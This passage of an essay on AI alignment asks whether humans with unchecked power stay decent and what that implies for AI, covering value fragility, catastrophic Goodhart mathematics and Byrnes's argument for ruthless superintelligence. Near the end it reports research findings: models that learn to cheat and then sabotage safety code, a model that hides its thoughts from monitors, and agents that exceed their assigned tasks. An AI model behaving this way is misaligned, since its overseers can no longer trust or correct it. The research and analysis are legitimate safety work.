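Optimists can accept nearly all of this. They need to show only that some people's restraint doesn't depend on fear, and such people clearly exist. The Spanish priest Bartolomé de las Casas held indigenous laborers on Hispaniola and Cuba, voluntarily gave them up in 1514, and spent the next fifty years campaigning against the system that had made him rich. His concern had a serious gap, since early in his campaign he proposed bringing enslaved Africans to replace indigenous workers, which he later bitterly regretted. But Las Casas never had total power, so his example shows only that some people's restraint survives where most of their neighbors have abandoned theirs.

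A more ambitious reply is that checks can *produce* inner restraint. In the model, the aversion is a fixed number, but people have to acquire it. A child who loses friends whenever she cheats may come to dislike cheating, and may later refuse to cheat even when nobody would know. Shard theory predicts this, because learned influences keep operating after the rewards that built them stop. The Moriori law may be an example. It probably took hold because feuds were ruinous on small islands, yet the elders kept to it when they were about to lose almost everything by doing so.

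Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore New York parking tickets because they had immunity. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that in the five years before that, Kuwait's diplomats averaged roughly 246 unpaid tickets each per year, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to have more unpaid tickets, even though all of them had the same immunity. It looks as though many diplomats had learned a norm at home and kept following it where nobody could enforce it. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic license plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98 percent, so enforcement was what mattered for many of the others.

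The same checks can therefore teach different lessons. Being punished for cheating can teach one child to dislike cheating and another to dislike getting caught, and their teacher may see no difference for years. AI developers have this problem whenever they penalize bad behavior they notice. How much the human result depends on inborn social drives is a separate dispute.

### What changes at godlike power

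Nobody has observed a person with secure control over everyone else, so any prediction has to extrapolate well beyond the evidence. We can't assume the trend continues, because some motives for restraint and some motives against it would disappear as a person gained that control.

A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no need for purges, but might have no need for people either. Leopold's agents brutalized the Congolese because they wanted labor, and other rulers have looked after their subjects because they wanted taxes and soldiers. A ruler with machines that could do all the work would lose a reason to exploit people and a reason to keep them alive. How the ruler treated them would then depend on what the ruler cared about for its own sake, which we can't learn from how people behave when others can check their power.

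The gain from harming people might also shrink. In the model, Mark hurts someone to get 10. If he could get the same 10 just as easily by harmless means, hurting people would gain him nothing extra, and his small aversion would be enough to stop him. A person with almost unlimited wealth has no reason to steal a stranger's 5 dollars. If most human wrongdoing comes from scarcity, great power might make people like Mark safer than they are now.

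Wealth would not help with desires that only other people can satisfy, such as the desire for obedience, revenge or someone else's humiliation. It also wouldn't help with a limitless desire, since anyone who wanted as much of the world as possible would always gain by taking what other people had.

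## The objection that human values diverge when optimized hard

Someone who has no wish to take anything from other people could still ruin the world for them if her idea of a good world differs from theirs. Suppose Anna and Clare both love dogs, adopt strays and would never knowingly hurt anyone. Anna thinks a dog's life goes well when the dog feels happy, while Clare thinks it goes well when the dog lives as dogs naturally do, running, hunting and choosing its own company. In an ordinary animal shelter, they agree about almost everything. But if each controlled a galaxy, Anna might fill hers with dogs asleep in permanent bliss and Clare might fill hers with wild packs, and each would think the other's galaxy was wasted.

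The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks whether most people's values diverge from one another when optimized hard. If they do, a kind person with unlimited power could be nearly as bad for everybody else as a badly trained AI.

### From fragile values to untrustworthy people

Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's view that value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth if it lacked one component of human values. Without boredom, people might replay one highly optimized experience forever. If they stopped caring about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If nobody valued consciousness, the future might contain much apparent flourishing that no one experiences.

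Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for this objection that Carlsmith has seen. If two sets of values agree only about ordinary options, the best possible option according to one may be no better than a random option according to the other. A random arrangement of matter is worthless to almost everybody. In the usual illustration, an AI that optimizes only for paperclips turns the whole universe into them.

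This argument applies to any two agents with slightly different values, not just to AIs, and people's values do differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an illusion machine, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of lost value. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups tend to think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the map. Statisticians call a milder version of this pattern "the tails come apart". For example, people with strong arms usually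 have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip.

Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families. Two complete egoists could have identical personalities and still be at odds, because each wants everything for themselves.

Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to drift when it reflects on them, because reality corrects false beliefs but not unusual values. Someone who wants a universe of sleeping dogs will never run into a fact that proves her wrong, as she would if she misjudged the strength of a bridge. Carlsmith asks why this shouldn't be equally true of people. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, so they start closer to each other than to an AI, but it isn't clear that they start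 close enough to end up agreeing.

Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that you can trust only your present self, since reading a book or falling in love could change your values slightly. One reader thought even this was too trusting, because people reflect well only among equals who can argue with them.

Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He thinks a great many people with such power would create a much better future than one full of paperclips, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live. This is his own judgment, and he doesn't argue for it at length.

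### The dilemma

The argument is a problem for anyone who fears slightly wrong values in an AI but would trust a typical person with unlimited power. If small differences in values ruin nearly everything under extreme optimization, then that person is dangerous too, because people's values also differ slightly from one another's. If slightly different values can still lead to a good future, then an AI whose values came out slightly wrong might lead to one too.

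A pessimist about AI can reply that value is fragile only beyond some threshold, and that the differences between Anna and Clare fall below it while the differences between either of them and an AI would fall above it. That could well be true, but it depends on how far apart people are, how far an AI would be from them, and where the threshold lies, and nobody has measured any of these. The reply also makes the dispute about how large the errors of AI training will be, which is easier to investigate than a general claim that any error is fatal.

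Optimists about the human case can't claim both that human values are safe because they are so similar to one another and that a machine's values need not be similar to ours. Their inference from decent people to decent machines works only if value is fairly robust, at least against the kinds of error that learning produces.

### What a correlation of 0.9 is worth

Part of this question is mathematical. Suppose Anna and Clare each score every option by how many standard deviations it lies above the average, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Anna picks her favorite from a million options.

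If both sets of scores follow bell curves and vary together in the simplest way (a joint normal distribution), Clare's expected score is always the same fraction of Anna's:

E[Clare's score | Anna's score = a] = 0.9 × a

The best of a million options scores about 4.9 for Anna on average, so Clare can expect about 4.4. If Clare chose for herself, she could expect 4.9, so she loses a tenth of the gain by letting Anna choose. Searching harder helps them both, since the best of a trillion options would score about 7.1 for Anna and 6.4 for Clare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the mathematics of flawed measures, describes a measure like this as inefficient but not doomed.

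Anna's score is 0.9 times Clare's score plus a difference that is independent of Clare's score and has a standard deviation of about 0.44. The result changes if this difference keeps the same standard deviation but is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. On a bell curve, a value eight standard deviations above average is about 50 billion times as rare as a value four above. In Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, doubling an already extreme value makes it only about eight times as rare.

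| Anna's pick from a million options | Typical score for Anna | Average score for Clare |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve differences | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Heavy-tailed differences | about 30 | about 0.1 |

The correlation is 0.9 in both rows. In the second row, Anna's favorite is almost always an option with an extremely large difference, so Clare gets little more than she would from a random option. If Anna had chosen from only ten options, Clare would have done about as well as in the bell-curve case. So neither of them could foresee this from years of agreeing over ordinary choices.

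Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They write the score that an agent optimizes as V + X, where V is what somebody really values and X is an error. In the example, V comes from Clare's values and X from whatever makes Anna's different. The agent accepts only options that score at least t, and t keeps rising. If V and X are independent, two cases are clear:

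- **Heavy-tailed error.** If X is heavy-tailed and extreme values of V are sufficiently rarer than extreme values of X, then E[V | V + X ≥ t] tends to the ordinary average of V. All the effort of searching gains Clare nothing.
- **Light-tailed error.** If extreme values of X become rare as fast as they do on a bell curve, and V has no upper limit, then E[V | V + X ≥ t] grows without limit.

"Sufficiently rarer" means that the chance of X exceeding t, divided by the chance of V exceeding t, must grow somewhat faster than t. If V and X have equally heavy tails, a very high total comes almost entirely from one of them, with even odds, so Clare would be about as likely to get a wonderful future as an indifferent one.

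Anna's normal conduct wouldn't be much protection. Kwa and colleagues also show that with heavy-tailed error, an agent can raise its score without limit while its overall behavior stays arbitrarily close to normal, by a standard measure of the difference between patterns of behavior. The agent only needs to do something extreme very rarely.

### Whether real differences look like this

Scores can easily become heavy-tailed when options differ enormously in scale. If Anna values happy dogs in proportion to their number, a plan that covers a galaxy might score billions of times higher for her than one that covers a single planet. If Clare cares only about the share of dogs that live naturally, her scores have a ceiling. So the damaging case can arise among ordinary people, but only if one of them has an unlimited desire and the means to pursue it.

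Direct evidence comes from AI rather than people. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that optimizing a language model too hard against a reward model lowers the language model's real quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the reward model's errors aren't independent of quality.

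Without independence, even light-tailed errors can do harm. In an example adapted from theirs, Anna and Clare agree perfectly about every option that Clare finds very good or very bad, but disagree widely about the ones she finds middling. Anna isn't biased on average, because she overrates as many of these as she underrates. But if she searches hard enough, the options she rates highest will nearly all be middling ones that she greatly overrates. Clare will never gain more than about one standard deviation, however many options Anna examines.

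A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought independence was implausible in most of the cases people worry about. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more smiling dolls than humans.

Human ideas about welfare may also agree only under familiar conditions. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, of getting what you want, or also of things like knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) note in *No Easy Eutopia* that these theories give similar advice today, because money, education and health help people by all three standards. A civilization that could design minds from scratch would have to choose between the theories, because it could create beings who feel constant bliss but know nothing and have no friends, or beings who get everything they want and feel very little. Anna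 and Clare would face the same choice about dogs once either could redesign one.

### The kinds of mistake that learning makes

Katja Grace questions Yudkowsky's examples of small differences. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, she points out that programs that learn to produce pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose, even though human faces could be called fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all. Similarly, deleting boredom from human values may be a small change to describe but a very unlikely mistake for a learner to make.

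People learn values from one another all the time, and imperfectly, but children rarely grow up with all of their parents' values except the dislike of monotony. This is a serious problem for any argument that small errors in learning values will be disastrous because some small changes to them would be.

Still, generating typical faces is different from searching for the image that scores highest as a face. Hibbard's smile-seeking AI could have known very well what a typical smile looks like and still have preferred the tiny molecular ones. Grace's example is good evidence that learned values will be roughly right, but weaker evidence that an agent could safely maximize them.

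### Leaving other people alone

The discussion so far assumes that a powerful person will rearrange everything to suit herself. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the AI that wants paperclips), denies that decent people treat others this way. He separates two fears about AI. One is that it will kill people and take what belongs to them, which would fail the minimal standard of safety. The other is that, even if it harms nobody, its values will decide what happens to most of the universe, which would fail at most the demanding standard.

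Carlsmith thinks niceness partly means giving other people's wishes some weight for their own sake. Yudkowsky once asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by very slow aliens whose society he would want to change. Fridman agreed that he wouldn't slaughter them all to escape. He could reach this conclusion without sharing the aliens' values, just by caring that they didn't want to die.

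Carlsmith then imagines a human sect whose members love paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbors kindly and keep stacks of paperclip boxes in their backyards. A liberal society would tolerate them as it tolerates stamp collectors. In his scenario, they become the most powerful group on Earth entirely through honest work and fair trade, continue to respect everyone's rights, and eventually turn nearly every available galaxy into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. But everybody else would still be alive, free and much richer than people are today, and he thinks losing a fair competition for unclaimed galaxies is very different from being murdered.

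If Anna is like this, Clare is safe with her at least by the minimal standard, even if their values diverge completely when optimized hard. One of Carlsmith's readers described the idea as a pointer from Anna's values to Clare's. If part of what Anna wants is for Clare to get whatever Clare wants, their values are linked and can't diverge in the same way. But this concern has to be a condition that Anna's plans must meet, because her love of dogs could outweigh it if it were just one more thing she valued.

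Respect for boundaries also has unclear limits. Carlsmith mentions disputes about property, taxation, wild animals' territory and when outsiders should step in to prevent cruelty in a private home. Anna would settle these questions herself, without the arguing and voting that societies use, and she might sincerely decide that Clare's wild packs were a form of cruelty she had a duty to stop. Carlsmith holds that only hard power and ethics make boundaries hold, so if nobody could check Anna, Clare would be relying on Anna's ethics alone.

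### Living among people with different values

Some critics think the argument proves too much. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that if other people's values are so different from yours, every birth adds someone who doesn't share your values and reduces your share of power, so population growth should be bad for you. Yet few people would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, although each person's share of power would be ten times as large. Larger populations bring more invention, specialization and trade.

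The commenter drew the same conclusion about adding billions of AIs with roughly human abilities, as long as they weren't warlike, took part in human culture and didn't unite against people. He suggested that an argument implying that ordinary population growth is bad needs revising before anyone applies it to AI.

He is right that living among agents with different values can be good for you, but newcomers to a population are useful neighbors partly because none of them can take everything. His conclusion also depends heavily on his provisos. Another participant replied that most people care about each other to some extent for its own sake, and that a world where 90 percent of people were sociopaths would be horrible to live in. The first commenter thought that laws and trade would keep even selfish people cooperating. Both described a world of many agents with limited power, so neither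 position is much evidence about a single agent with control over all the others.

Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem is largely about the balance of power, since people have never shared a single set of values and mostly haven't had to find out what their neighbors would do as dictators. He adds that spreading power among many agents isn't enough, because if all the powerful ones are indifferent to people, people will probably fare badly however well those agents get along.

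### How close a human future would come to the best one

In the *Better Futures* essays, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how good the future would be if humanity survived. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a *mostly-great* future as one with at least half that value. They measure value by gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and early extinction is better than getting that future for certain.

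Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended and nature has recovered. Most people would probably accept this future at once, but they think it might not be mostly great, because it could contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants never noticed. The inhabitants might mistreat digital minds, for example, or stay on a few planets when they could have filled galaxies with good lives.

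*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* models the value of the future as the product of many factors. If ten factors were each at 90 percent, the future would get 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, of the best possible value. If nine were at 100 percent and one at 10 percent, it would get 10 percent. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one never gives a negative number, so the model can't represent futures that would be worse than nothing.

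A low percentage can also sound worse than it is. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best future, but would still have much that is good. So Carlsmith can be right that many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, even if nearly all of them would miss most of the possible value.

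Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people would come to agree on what is best and then pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt the view, held by some readers of their drafts, that even a global dictator would probably work out what is valuable and bring it about. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so the closeness of their values today is weak evidence of where those values would end up after much more reflection.

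Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after the United States government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Pressure like this wouldn't affect somebody with unlimited power. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause much moral disagreement, but people who start from different values might still reach different conclusions. They might also not want to act on what their advisers found.

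MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, and Forethought's essay gives 5 to 10 percent. These are personal judgments, and they depend heavily on measuring every future against the best one. But if they are roughly right, human control falls far short of that standard on average. It would then be much easier for an AI with imperfect values to do as well as people would, though an AI that killed everyone or cared about nothing of worth would still do worse.

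MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is for some people to aim at what is really best and trade with others who want different things. Suppose Anna and Clare each control half of the galaxies, and each values an outcome in proportion to the number of galaxies she can use as she likes. Each gets half of what she would get by ruling alone, whereas Clare might get almost nothing if Anna ruled alone. If Anna's sleeping dogs need only energy and Clare's packs need habitable planets, they can trade and both get more than half. A thousand factions with completely different goals would each start with only a thousandth of the galaxies, so they would depend much more on finding such trades. But Anna has a reason to trade only while Clare controls something Anna wants. If Anna could take every galaxy without a fight, Clare would get a share only if Anna cared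 enough to give her one.

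## Whether human kindness is learned or built in, and what carries over to AI

Whether Anna would care enough to give Clare anything depends on what makes people care about one another. If any good learner picks up kindness by living among others, an AI could pick it up too. But if kindness depends on inborn drives, an AI without those drives could learn as well as any person and never become kind. Developers who didn't know about those drives could reproduce everything else that makes people kind and still fail.

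### Ruthlessness as the default

Steven Byrnes, who ended up mostly pessimistic about the analogy with evolution, thinks human kindness depends on a particular kind of inborn reward. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that unless researchers invent something new, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies.

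Byrnes begins by supposing that such an AI founds a company and runs it successfully for years. Random actions would almost never produce a successful company, so the AI must have some way to find the rare actions that do. Byrnes thinks only two methods are powerful enough in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. He calls the other *consequentialism*, meaning that the AI has goals for what happens and searches for actions that will achieve them. Reinforcement learning and planning both work this way, and Byrnes expects the most dangerous future systems to combine them, as he thinks the brain does.

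A search like this will use any means that works. If designers reward an AI for making someone happy, it may find that forcibly drugging the person scores best. If they penalize it for lying, they can only penalize the lies they notice, so it learns not to get caught. Byrnes says people who built such systems before language models took over the field know this pattern from experience.

One commenter asked what rules out a third method. Byrnes replied that if another approach looked capable of producing superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of the two methods he names, and the leading AI systems already combine the two.

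Humans also learn from rewards and make plans, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave people. He imagines an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard, where nobody will ever know how she behaves. He expects more than 90 percent of mothers to comfort the daughter rather than walk away and do the dishes. A critic agreed about mothers but said that many grown children don't look after their parents. If that's true, it fits Byrnes's view quite well, because people who had learned a general lesson about caring for family would presumably look after their parents too.

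### Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes describes the instinct he considers most important. Suppose Ruth, who remained averse to harming people when nobody could punish her, finds a wallet on an empty street. On Byrnes's account, her honesty develops in four steps.

1. Ruth has inborn circuitry, probably in a small region deep in the brain called the hypothalamus, that makes her feel good when someone she likes feels good and bad when that person feels bad. Byrnes calls this *Sympathy Reward*.
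2. When her sister is paying attention to her, the same circuitry responds to how her sister feels about *Ruth*. Her sister's admiration is rewarding and her disgust is painful. Byrnes calls this *Approval Reward*.
3. The reward carries over to similar situations, including ones where Ruth is alone and only imagines what her sister would think.
4. Ruth's own thoughts can now set off the reward. When she considers keeping the wallet, she feels ashamed at once, and when she decides to return it, she feels proud. After many such moments she thinks of herself as an honest person and wants to stay one.

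Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they see a robot follow a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting people to notice it following rules, so it would have no reason to follow them when nobody is watching. The button responds only to behavior someone sees, while Ruth's circuitry also responds to her plans and desires. Turner, by contrast, expected a robot trained to collect trash to form habits about trash. The two disagree partly because Turner was mostly discussing learners that don't plan.

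Nobody has yet confirmed that the circuit exists in the form Byrnes proposes. One reader also complained that he uses the idea to explain too much. Byrnes thinks, for example, that people who save for a car are mainly enjoying their pride in saving, and that a teenager who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor needs some immediate reward of the same kind. A theory this flexible is hard to refute, so it would be more convincing if it predicted something surprising. Few people would deny that approval is a strong motive, and the dispute is mostly about how much of human morality it explains.

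The instincts aren't entirely kind. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that the same circuitry makes people enjoy the suffering of those they see as enemies. He would leave this out of an AI. Sympathy Reward alone could also be dangerous, because a powerful agent that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and put them on heroin drips. He thinks Approval Reward counteracts this in humans by making them proud of respecting what others want.

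Byrnes is less sure that Approval Reward would survive great power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligence might be so good at deception that getting caught would be unthinkable, and if it craved admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. But he also notices that he dislikes lying to people who wouldn't mind, and that some people try to live up to a cartoon character, even though the character can't find out what they do. He concludes that some motives of this kind would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they developed in the right way.

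A commenter on *6 reasons* described deliberately replacing the imagined people whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character of their own choosing. Afterward, the commenter said, they felt proud of doing selfish things, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is one stranger's account of their own mind, but it suggests that an agent able to edit itself could keep the reward circuitry and still lose the restraint.

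### What the genome can specify

Shard theorists agree with Byrnes that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its learning and thinking, starts out largely untrained. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner infers from this that the genome can't hardcode many human values and biases. If you train an artificial neural network on pictures, it is hard to find the part that represents "tree", because nobody chose where the concept would form. Similarly, the genome can't attach fear directly to a person's concept of death, because there is no way to predict where in the brain that concept will form.

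Genes can still favor some values indirectly. Research on the fear of snakes suggests that people have an inborn tendency to notice snakelike shapes, which makes it easier for them to learn to fear snakes. This is compatible with Turner's argument, because the inborn tendency responds to a simple shape and the person learns the rest.

Approval Reward also has to work indirectly, since the genome can't locate Ruth's concept of her sister's disappointment. In Byrnes's proposal, the brain learns concepts for its own feelings, and the circuitry then responds when those concepts come up in thoughts about someone else. Shard theorists and Byrnes agree that people learn their values from inborn rewards, but disagree about how unusual the rewards must be. Pope, citing people born blind, thinks quite different rewards would lead to similar values, while Byrnes thinks the values depend mostly on a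 strange and specific kind of reward.

### What twins show

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) criticized shard theory as close to a "blank slate" theory and cited evidence that genes influence political, religious and moral values. He also thought Turner's argument would wrongly rule out hearts and retinas, which the genome builds without being able to scan the finished organ. This only partly answers Turner, whose claim is about concepts that form in unpredictable places, while a heart forms in the same place in everyone.

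Miller's evidence comes largely from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so researchers attribute the extra similarity of identical twins to their genes. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences, and a simple estimate is

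heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins).

If identical twins' empathy scores correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.26, heritability is 2 × (0.50 − 0.26) = 0.48. This assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect empathy.

Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49 percent. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40 percent. A meta-analysis of empathy by Lior Abramson and colleagues (2020) found a heritability of about 48 percent for sharing other people's feelings and 27 percent for working out what they feel. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) followed more than 9,000 pairs of twins in Britain and asked the parents how kind and helpful their children were. Genetic differences explained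 32 percent of the variation at age two and 61 percent at age seven, while the share explained by the shared home fell from 47 percent to 3 percent.

Miller thought a rise like this was hard to reconcile with shard theory, which he took to say that genes act mostly before birth. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, a commenter pointed out that inborn rewards can change as people grow up, as when sex drive increases at puberty. The commenter also noted that a neural network can start with random settings and still have a structure that its designers chose. Genes could similarly affect how much a child enjoys company, or how quickly parts of the brain learn, without containing any values. Mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution is very unlikely to have encoded algebra in the genome.

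Miller's numbers rule out a true blank slate, but neither Pope nor Byrnes believes in one. Heritability also measures differences between people, not what they have in common. Genes give people two legs, but the heritability of leg number is probably very low, since most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or disease. If nearly everyone had the same strong Approval Reward, twin studies would barely detect it. To see what it does, researchers would have to study people in whom it is weak or missing.

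### People who seem to lack it

The nearest thing to such people may be those with *psychopathy*, a combination of callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. In *6 reasons* and its discussion, Byrnes uses the word sociopathy for much the same thing and attributes it mainly to weak Approval and Sympathy Reward. He estimates that about 99 percent of people want to follow and enforce social norms for their own sake, which helps them deal with the remaining 1 percent. A commenter who largely agrees with his 2026 essay put sociopaths at about 10 percent. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined surveys of more than 11,000 adults and estimated that 4.5 percent had psychopathy, or 1.2 percent by the standard clinical checklist, so the estimate depends a lot on the test.

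Callousness appears early and has a strong genetic component. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) asked teachers to rate callousness in 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins. Genetic differences explained about 67 percent of the gap between extremely callous children and the rest, and the researchers found no effect of the twins' shared home. Laboratory work suggests that psychopathy involves a weaker response to other people's distress. James Blair and colleagues (1997) showed pictures to 18 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 other prisoners and measured sweat on their skin, a sign of emotional arousal. The prisoners with psychopathy reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures.

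Psychopathy is fairly good evidence for Byrnes. People with psychopathy learn a language, grow up among other people and make plans, often without coming to care much about anyone. General learning ability and a human upbringing don't seem to be enough to make someone care about others. It isn't a clean experiment, though, because many people with psychopathy are also unusually impulsive or fearless.

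Other studies leave more room for learning. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adopted children and their birth mothers, most of whom had little or no contact with the children. Children of more antisocial birth mothers tended to be more callous at 27 months, but the link was weaker if the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched videos of hands touching affectionately or causing pain. Brain regions involved in sharing others' feelings responded less in the offenders than in 26 other men, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the videos felt. The offenders seem able to share others' feelings but rarely do so unprompted. A similar pattern in a powerful AI would be worrying.

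One of Byrnes's commenters drew a hopeful lesson from how rare such people are. Our ancestors needed allies, and allies are good at spotting someone who only pretends to care, so evolution mostly produced people who do care. Developers could put similar pressure on AI, and unlike our ancestors' allies, they can watch everything it does and examine its internal workings. Byrnes answered that developers usually write a reward function themselves instead of letting something like evolution search for one, and that a smart enough AI could work out what they were looking for. He also thinks that training an AI whenever its internal workings reveal a plot would teach it to hide its thoughts. The commenter is right that it's hard to fool close friends for decades, but that depends on the friends being about as clever as the person they are judging.

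### Kindness by imitation

Language models may have acquired human restraint without any of these drives. They first learn to predict huge amounts of human text, a stage called *pretraining*, and developers then adjust them with other methods, including reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks that nearly all their abilities come from pretraining. The people they imitate mostly aren't ruthless, so he doesn't expect the models to be ruthless by default. Cohen and Hutter use a similar idea to argue that imitation is safe. Byrnes also sees signs in the models of the behavior that Approval Reward produces in people.

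Byrnes doesn't think imitation can produce a superintelligence. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet people invented farming, science and industry with no outside teacher. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. To build up new sciences, they would have to keep changing their own internal settings, and they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would pile up. They could instead keep whatever worked, but that would be selecting for results, and Byrnes expects that selection to gradually replace what they had learned from people.

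Suppose each round of new learning replaces 5 percent of what shapes the models' behavior. After 100 rounds, the share left from pretraining is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 percent. One of his critics proposed training the models in good character the whole time. If a tenth of every round is such training, its share settles at about 10 percent. But the calculation can't show whether that would be enough to restrain the other 90 percent.

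The same critic thought it more than 50 percent likely that language models could become very capable and stay nice, though he was more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes replied that learning without limit needs an outside standard to keep it on course, and that the AI would eventually serve this standard ruthlessly. The critic answered that people learn in light of values they already have, and often notice when achieving a smaller goal has harmed what they care about. He argued that an AI that started out decent could check its own learning the same way.

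Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't imitate the way people invent things, social instincts included. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the change between the two well enough to teach itself a subject that doesn't exist yet. This is a claim about what language models can do, so it can be tested on each new generation of them. Even if a model could do this, Byrnes thinks it would have to rely on ruthless search.

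He said what would count against his view. He would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, and the model didn't behave like a psychopath. He would probably also be confused if a model were still decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.

Byrnes thinks that a way to make a powerful planner kind "probably exists", because people are such planners and many of them are kind. But he calls the human example suggestive rather than airtight, since kindness might require growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed. So the example gives him a reason to look for the method, but not to expect developers to use it by accident.

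### What recent experiments found

Experiments on language models provide direct evidence of how trained values generalize. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and didn't know about. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were disturbing, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never gave such answers. Training on the same kind of code had almost no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class.

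The model behaves more as if it had learned to play a bad character. That differs somewhat from the ruthlessness Byrnes predicts, because praising slavery doesn't help with writing code. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found support for this inside models trained in similar ways. One pattern of internal activity strongly predicted the bad behavior, and it also occurred when models read the words of morally dubious characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the bad behavior. A model that learns from human text apparently learns about villains as well as decent people, and fairly little training can switch it from acting like one to acting like the other.

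Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied something closer to Byrnes's worry. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an account of OpenAI agents that had gone well beyond their assigned task.

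When the Anthropic researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. Rewarding the same actions therefore led to very different values, depending on what the model had reason to think those actions meant. Similarly, an actor can play a thief every night without becoming one.

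## How humanity has used its power over animals and ecosystems

Humanity has had real power over other animals for thousands of years, unlike the models in these experiments, which had none over anyone. Animals can't vote, sue or win a war, so humanity's treatment of them is the clearest record of how learned human values affect beings that cannot resist.

### Animals killed for food

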